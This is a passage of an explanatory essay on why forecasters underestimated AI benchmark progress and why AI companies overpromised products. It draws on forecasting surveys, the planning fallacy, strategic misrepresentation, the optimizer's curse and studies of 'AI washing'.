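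Some forecasters also learned from earlier errors, despite their reliance on base rates. *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's 2023 review of his forecasting project, quotes an entrant in the 2022 tournament who had seen how badly the Hypermind crowd did on MATH and took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters still did not raise their MATH forecasts enough.

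### Doubting the recent trend

AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to its older pace. He often forecast halfway between the two, which also made his forecasts too low because progress stayed fast. He writes that he had corrected this mistake and his misreading of small scores by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

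The expert panel's FrontierMath forecasts suggest the same doubt. The median expert expected a rise from 19% to 31% by the end of 2025. Measured from April 2025, when OpenAI released the model that had scored 19%, that is a pace of about 1 a year in log-odds. But the forecasts for 2027 and 2030, 55% and 75%, imply a pace of 0.5 a year and then 0.3. If the experts had continued their own pace for 2025, they would have forecast about 76% for 2027 and 98% for 2030. The actual pace up to September 2026 was about 3 a year, so the experts expected too slow a pace at first and then expected it to slow further.

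Forecasters had good reasons to expect a slowdown, because the hardest problems usually remain until last and some problems contain errors. Expecting a slowdown is harder to justify for METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit. In spring 2026, the expert panel expected it to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, doubling every seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. Applying that pace to the panel's measure would have given a forecast of nearly eight hours.

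The Redwood Research post also says that its author found Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 well above expectations, raised those expectations, and then found Opus 4.6 above them again. Someone who has adjusted fully should expect too much about as often as too little, so the second surprise suggests that the adjustment was too small, though one repeat is weak evidence.

Outdated starting figures lowered some forecasts further. The AI Digest survey first showed respondents a best SWE-bench Verified score of 55% and changed it to 71.7% some weeks later. Epoch AI found that some forecasts of slower progress were based on the old figure. A participant in the Hypermind contest suspected that its display of current scores led uninformed entrants to guess low.

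A wrong starting figure can also make a forecast more accurate. AI Digest respondents saw a FrontierMath score of 24%, which OpenAI had measured itself, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's own tests, where the same model scored only 18.7%. Respondents expected a rise of 0.75 in log-odds from the higher figure, and the score rose by 1.09 from the lower one. Their median forecast of 40% was nearly perfect partly because the high starting figure offset their underestimate of the rise.

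### How hard the tasks seemed

Epoch AI read the written explanations of a few dozen respondents to the AI Digest survey. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Others overestimated companies' reluctance to publish high scores, thinking they would want to avoid the scrutiny that a model good at hacking attracts.

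On OSWorld, respondents with low forecasts thought the tasks required understanding what was on a screen, which language models did badly. Those with high forecasts saw a set of engineering problems that companies would solve with enough effort. It turned out that a program could do many of the tasks by typing commands, without using the screen.

Forecasters also misjudged what a test measured in biology. Under its rules, OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued, probably correctly, that helping an expert develop a new threat would be hard, but they overlooked how likely it was that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training.

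Judging problems by how hard they are for humans can also lead people to expect too much. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. According to Epoch AI's review, a score of 75% by the end of 2025 had therefore seemed reasonable if models could solve most of the graduate problems, but the result was 40.7%. Models did not progress through the levels in order, and sometimes guessed the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

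Mayland guards against this error by recalling Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The paradox is a reason for forecasters to distrust their intuitions about difficulty, but it doesn't show which way to adjust.

### New methods and more money

A trend line is based only on what earlier systems could do. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled all its runs of existing models and estimated that repeated attempts would bring their combined total to 70% of the problems, even under generous assumptions. That estimate may well have been right about those models, but newer ones reached 94% by September 2026.

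Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, produced the clearest break from the earlier trend. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% within weeks of the benchmark's release. Forecasters had not anticipated the new method, and the AI Digest forecasts they made before o3 for the end of 2025 had a median about 30% below the eventual result. The median of those made after o3 was about 10% too high.

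Some new methods can be foreseen, however. Before forecasting the MATH score for June 2023, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, and he checked the list in *AI forecasting two years in*. The record-setting system was built on GPT-4, so a larger model contributed, as he had predicted. Its makers had also trained it to write out its steps in a fixed format. He thought this had added about 8 points, within the range he had allowed for better step-by-step reasoning. Another item on his list, a better way of choosing among many attempts, added about 10 points in the paper on that system, but it broke the contest's rules on training data. He had left out that larger models also learn from more text. Most of the improvements he had thought merely possible did happen.

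Some of the relevant information was secret. One entrant in the 2022 tournament withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did. Outsiders were forecasting when an existing score would be published.

Spending on AI also grew faster than many expected. Entrants in the 2022 tournament seem to have greatly underestimated growth in the cost of the largest training runs, which very likely lowered their benchmark forecasts. By contrast, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, with predicting in a 2021 essay that by 2023 AI revenue would pay for training runs costing $100 million or more. In the same essay, Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason.

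Underestimating investment cannot explain every low forecast. In the contest that Open Philanthropy commissioned, the Metaculus crowd overestimated progress in computing hardware and still underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### Ranges that were too narrow

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt says that most novice forecasters do not realise how wide a 95% range has to be. For the 2024 MATH score, his median forecast was 80.7% and his 95th percentile was 97.5%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. A good 95th percentile leaves a 5% chance of a higher score. A year later, the Metaculus crowd saw a 7% chance that the score would pass Steinhardt's 95th percentile, a 15% chance that it would pass the experts' and a 25% chance that it would pass the superforecasters'.

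The AI Digest survey provides a larger test. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about 35 to 40% of them gave a usable one. Good ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time:

| Question | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern about AI | 73.0% |
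| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 57.7% |

On the five benchmarks, the forecasters' ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. The OSWorld figure may be too high, because Epoch AI corrected that outcome upwards after its review appeared. People who gave a range had probably thought harder than those who didn't. Even so, ranges were not generally too narrow in 2025, at least among people who followed AI closely, and they failed seriously only on revenue.

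Narrow forecast ranges also can't explain why forecasts were too low, because they make ordinary errors look like big surprises whether the result is above or below the median.

### The exceptions

The AI Digest respondents avoided the mistakes described above but overestimated SWE-bench Verified, so caution alone does not explain forecasters' errors. They had sensible reasons to expect a high score. Coding suited reasoning models, companies were working hard to raise their scores on that benchmark, and scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI thought all these arguments were broadly correct and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

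The same respondents underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, their median forecasts implied log-odds rises of 0.75 to 1.5, measured from o3's scores where o3 had raised the best result. The actual rises ranged from 0.5 to 2.1. The average rise was 1.4, against a forecast of 1.1, which is a modest underestimate, but some errors on single benchmarks were large. The OSWorld comparison is shaky because OSWorld's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

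Forecasters were not always cautious. Entrants in the 2022 tournament expected far too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, and superforecasters have sometimes predicted faster AI progress than other groups. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports predictions of when AI will beat superforecasters on a benchmark of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters know forecasting especially well, which suggests that their low forecasts elsewhere came partly from unfamiliarity with the field.

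Nardo attributes the success of the best AI forecasters to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when they led to predictions that sounded like science fiction. The same forecasters did worse where no such graph existed. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened as he described, and *AI 2027* wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. This supports the idea that the forecasters' method mattered more than their temperament, although Nardo chose forecasters already known for having been right.

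A sceptic could reply that there is little to explain, because many of the misses share a cause, as those on the 2022 tournament's four AI questions probably did. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks rise and fall together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. If n benchmarks all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent ones, so twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. On this view, most of the dozens of missed forecasts came from two bursts of unexpected progress, one in language models around 2022 and one in reasoning models from late 2024.

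The timing of the errors partly supports this. A fixed tendency to guess low should produce low forecasts every year, but Steinhardt and Metaculus predicted MATH scores well for 2023, and the AI Digest median was close on two of five benchmarks for 2025. If progress is equally likely to be faster or slower than a good forecast predicts, it would be faster twice in a row by chance one time in four.

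Luck explains the size of the misses less well, because a sound forecast leaves room for bursts of progress. The Hypermind crowd gave less than a 5% chance to a MATH score as high as the one a model reached ten months later, even though LAMBADA's first year was a precedent for such a burst. The typical expert on the panel gave FrontierMath about a one-in-four chance of passing 93% by the end of 2030, and so must have thought it much less likely by September 2026. By then, the jumps on MATH and ARC-AGI had already shown how quickly a new kind of model could raise benchmark scores.

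## Why companies promised too much

Companies may promise too much because they misjudge how much work remains, or because bold promises bring in money. Promises can also be too bold on average without anyone misjudging or exaggerating, if companies announce the most hopeful of several honest estimates. The launches people remember may also not be typical.

### The planning fallacy

Scientists and writers often underestimate how long a project will take, even when their earlier projects ran late. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) called this the planning fallacy. Planners think through the steps of the current project and pay little attention to how long similar projects took. They leave out each possible setback because it looks unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen can be large.

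Suppose a company has a prototype of an AI assistant and must finish ten more tasks to turn it into a product, such as speeding it up, connecting it to other firms' apps and passing a security review. If each task has an independent 90% chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A manager who looks at the tasks one at a time sees little reason to expect a delay.

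Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the error among Canadian students, who predicted when they would finish their own work:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
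| School work, after stating its deadline | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |

The students' tasks took between 1.2 and 1.8 times as long as predicted, and the averages leave out students who never finished. The thesis writers also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half had finished by then. Siri took about 2.3 times as long as Apple had promised, so a somewhat larger underestimate than the students' would explain the delay. An error of that size would not explain the delay in the self-driving car Musk promised in 2015, which took at least five times as long as he said.

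Some students thought aloud while predicting. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3% and past problems 1%. When students explained why earlier work had been late, they tended to blame outside events that would not recur. The bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the prediction.

Students who predicted when somebody else would finish made the opposite mistake and expected the work to take longer than it did. They also relied more on that person's record. This difference could explain both errors about AI, since a company's staff may promise products too early because they plan forwards, and outsiders may forecast progress too late because they rely on past results. But it doesn't fit METR's first trial, in which economists with no part in the work expected AI to save more time than the programmers themselves did.

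The planning fallacy concerns the future, so it can't explain false statements about a product that already exists, such as Workado's claim of 98.3% accuracy. It is also unclear whether the optimism is always sincere. Kahneman and Tversky write that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check their predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the others. But a comment on *Planning Fallacy*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes Wikipedia's account of an experiment in which anonymous predictions showed no optimism, which suggests that the optimism was meant to impress others. That account is third-hand, so the students' results deserve more weight.

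### Strategic misrepresentation

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks many promoters know they are promising too much. He calls this strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately misstating a project's costs or benefits to get it approved.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and final costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. Rail projects overran by 45% on average and roads by 20%.

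Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argue that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost. Honest optimists should also learn from their mistakes, yet the estimates were no better than those of 70 years before. Promoters gain a lot from a low estimate and rarely face much of a penalty for it, so deliberate understatement seemed to them the best explanation. Martin Wachs, a researcher on transport planning, provided some direct support. He had interviewed planners, engineers and economists who told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors did not claim to have proved that lying was the main cause.

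When Eurotunnel sold shares in 1987 to build the Channel Tunnel, it was in a similar position to a technology company raising money. It told investors in its prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

Kahneman disagreed about the motive. In a 2003 exchange in the *Harvard Business Review*, he and Dan Lovallo questioned the assumption that experts learn from their own and others' mistakes. The study of Canadian students supports him, because the students reported finishing about two-thirds of their earlier projects late but kept making optimistic predictions. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Flyvbjerg writes that he and Kahneman later agreed that honest error and deliberate distortion both play a part, and that distortion matters more as the stakes and the pressure rise. He adds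 that power may worsen honest error too, citing an experiment in which people made to feel powerful underestimated more.

Flagship AI launches are at the high-pressure end of that scale. Companies compete for investors, staff and customers, and *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes promoters who misstate their figures to win funding over rival projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) links deliberate distortion to principal–agent problems, in which one person acts for another but has different interests. An executive who announces a feature may be praised that day, while engineers have to build it and buyers bear the loss if it is late.

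Still, organisations under pressure don't always overpromise. According to Flyvbjerg, NASA's engineers first estimated that the Apollo Moon programme would cost $10 billion. Its administrators objected that the estimate assumed everything would work, and the engineers raised it to $13 billion. The administrators then asked Congress for $20 billion, got it, and delivered the programme on budget.

### Payoffs for a forecaster and a company

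Suppose a forecaster and a start-up both think there is a 30% chance that a new assistant will work by December. The forecaster wants a low Brier score, meaning a small squared error. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't control the first part, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.57, so the forecaster should report the honest figure, 30%.

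If the start-up announces that the assistant is still in testing, it will sell $2 million of subscriptions. If it promises that the assistant will work by December, it will sell $5 million, but missing the date will cost $4 million in refunds and legal settlements.

| | Cautious statement | Bold statement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 for "30%" | 0.57 for "90%" |
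| Start-up's expected income | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |

The bold promise pays better even though the start-up expects to break it. A bold claim pays better when the extra income exceeds the chance of missing multiplied by the cost of missing. With these numbers, that means any chance of success above 25%. A customer who reads "by December" therefore learns only that the company thinks its chance of meeting the date is above 25%. If missing the date cost $5 million, the threshold would rise to 40%.

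The actual penalties in the product cases were modest. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000. If Tsai is right that Apple's customers will get about $25 each, they will get back about 3% of the price of an $800 phone. Damage to a company's reputation may cost it much more, but nobody has measured that, and Musk kept setting new dates after missing earlier ones. The example shows that a company could gain by overpromising, but it doesn't show that Apple or any other company made that calculation.

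Not all forecasters have a reason to be honest either. A contest that pays only the top few entrants can reward an extreme forecast, because a long shot may win and a sensible forecast probably won't. Grace's survey did not reward accuracy. Even a good scoring rule gives people a reason to say what they believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs accurate, so it doesn't explain why forecasts were too low.

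### Studies of "AI washing"

Researchers call exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI "AI washing". *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares how much companies on the Chinese stock market talk about AI with how much they invest in it. It measures investment more broadly than earlier studies, which usually relied on patents or capital spending alone. Companies that talked more about AI did not reliably invest more in it, and the mismatch was greater among companies that had trouble raising money.

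That second result fits strategic misrepresentation, since a company short of money gains most from impressing investors. Honest optimism would not obviously lead to it, though struggling companies might sincerely plan AI projects that they then can't afford. The study also found that long-term institutional investors could identify the exaggerators, partly by visiting the companies, and reduced their holdings in them. Exaggeration should therefore work best on audiences that can't check the claims, such as customers who see only an advertisement.

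Comparing how much a company talks about AI with how much it invests in it doesn't show whether its products match its launch claims. A company can spend heavily on AI that doesn't work, or spend little and sell a good product built on another firm's model. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) notes that researchers have no consistent criteria for deciding whether a company is AI washing or how badly, so nobody can say how common it is among AI companies.

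### The optimizer's curse

Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors should balance out is flawed because they balance across all the projects considered, but not across those chosen. People tend to choose projects that look good, and some look good only because the estimate was too favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased.

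A company can promise too much even when its teams' estimates are honest and unbiased. Suppose ten teams are each building a feature that will take 12 months, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 3 months. The company announces the feature with the earliest estimated date. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, so the announced date will be about 7.4 months away. The feature will take about 1.6 times as long as promised.

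*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. If A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is really best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's. So A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. B's excess averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so A's excess averages zero or more.

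The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option that looks best is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found that their original paper had overstated how much it shrinks. With three options one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they first printed. If three features would actually take 9, 12 and 15 months, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 3 months, the announced date would still be about 1.6 months too early on average.

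The curse is also weaker when teams make the same errors. If every team wrongly assumes that the company's next model will arrive on time, all their estimates will be too early, and picking the earliest adds little further error. AI features often depend on the same model, so the example of ten independent teams probably overstates the effect.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested whether selection could explain overruns like those Flyvbjerg found. They took 461 proposed Swedish transport projects, treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors with no bias, and chose the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average overruns of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced about 30%. The real average of 28% is therefore possible without any lying, provided that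 estimates are quite inaccurate and strongly influence which projects go ahead. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception happens, but argue that a record of mostly overruns doesn't prove it.

A company can correct for the curse by checking how late its previously announced products were and discounting its most hopeful estimate accordingly. If its launches are late by the same factor year after year, the curse is a poor excuse. The curse also can't explain claims based on a large test, where there is little random error to select. Workado's figure, for example, came from the wrong kind of text, not from luck.

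Luck raises benchmark records in the same way, because a record is the best of many scores. That makes forecasts look only a few points too low, but the Hypermind crowd missed the MATH score by 38 points.

### Launches that people remember

A heavily promoted product that fails gets news stories and lawsuits, while one that slightly exceeds its maker's claims gets neither. Suppose 50 of 100 launches fall short of their makers' claims and 50 exceed them. If people notice 40% of the first group and 4% of the second, they will know of 20 overpromises and two underpromises. About 91% of the cases they know of would be overpromises, although only half of all the launches fell short.

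Selective memory could therefore explain nearly all of the one-sidedness in the product record. Siri was late and Devin failed most of its trial tasks, but because of selective memory, we can't infer from such cases how common these failures are. The review of Epic's hospital tools is a partial check, though only on one company. All six outside results were below Epic's figures, which would happen only one time in 64 if each result were equally likely to be above or below.

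This kind of selection affects the forecasting record less, because a tournament lists its questions beforehand and scores every forecast. Organisers can still introduce selection when they choose the questions, since they prefer benchmarks on which AI does badly to saturated ones, which leave nothing to predict. Some of those low scores have a temporary cause, such as an awkward answer format, which the next model overcomes. Kahneman and Tversky call this regression towards the mean, where an unusually low first result tends to be followed by a higher one. A forecaster who expects an ordinary rise will then guess too low.

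But the forecasters could see that the benchmark scores were low and could have allowed for that. The choice of hard questions also doesn't explain why forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, which organisers did not choose for being low. Selection by observers could account for much of the contrast between the two records by making the companies' record look worse than it was, but it accounts for little of the forecasters' error.

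### Telling honest error from overstatement

Repeated misses without revision are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they seem. Flyvbjerg treats the lack of learning as a sign of dishonesty, but the Canadian students also knew that their work usually ran late and stayed optimistic. Musk's dates for superhuman AI moved back by about a year each year, which could reflect either sincere optimism or the attention he gains from a near date. A private forecast made at the same time would help to distinguish the two, particularly if its date was later than the public one.

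Penalties provide a better test of whether promoters exaggerate on purpose. Heavier penalties for missed promises should make deliberate exaggerators more cautious but barely affect sincere optimists. After the lawsuit, Apple made a dated promise about Siri in June 2026 and kept it. This is consistent with penalties making Apple more cautious, but the company may simply have learned from the first delay or had software that was nearly finished.

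Internal documents can show what a company knew when it made a claim. Bloomberg's report on the state of the Siri prototype is evidence against Apple's advertisements, but it is weaker evidence against the promise to deliver within a year, because engineers with a bad prototype can still believe they will fix it. A staged demonstration is stronger evidence because the people who edit the film know what was staged. Google's staff knew that Gemini had not watched live video or heard spoken questions.

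Workado and DoNotPay fit neither explanation neatly. They did little or no testing, so they may not have known how far their claims were from the truth. Skipping tests can be profitable for the same reason a bold promise can. Testing costs money, and after a bad result a company can no longer honestly make the claim. The FTC removes that advantage by requiring advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim.
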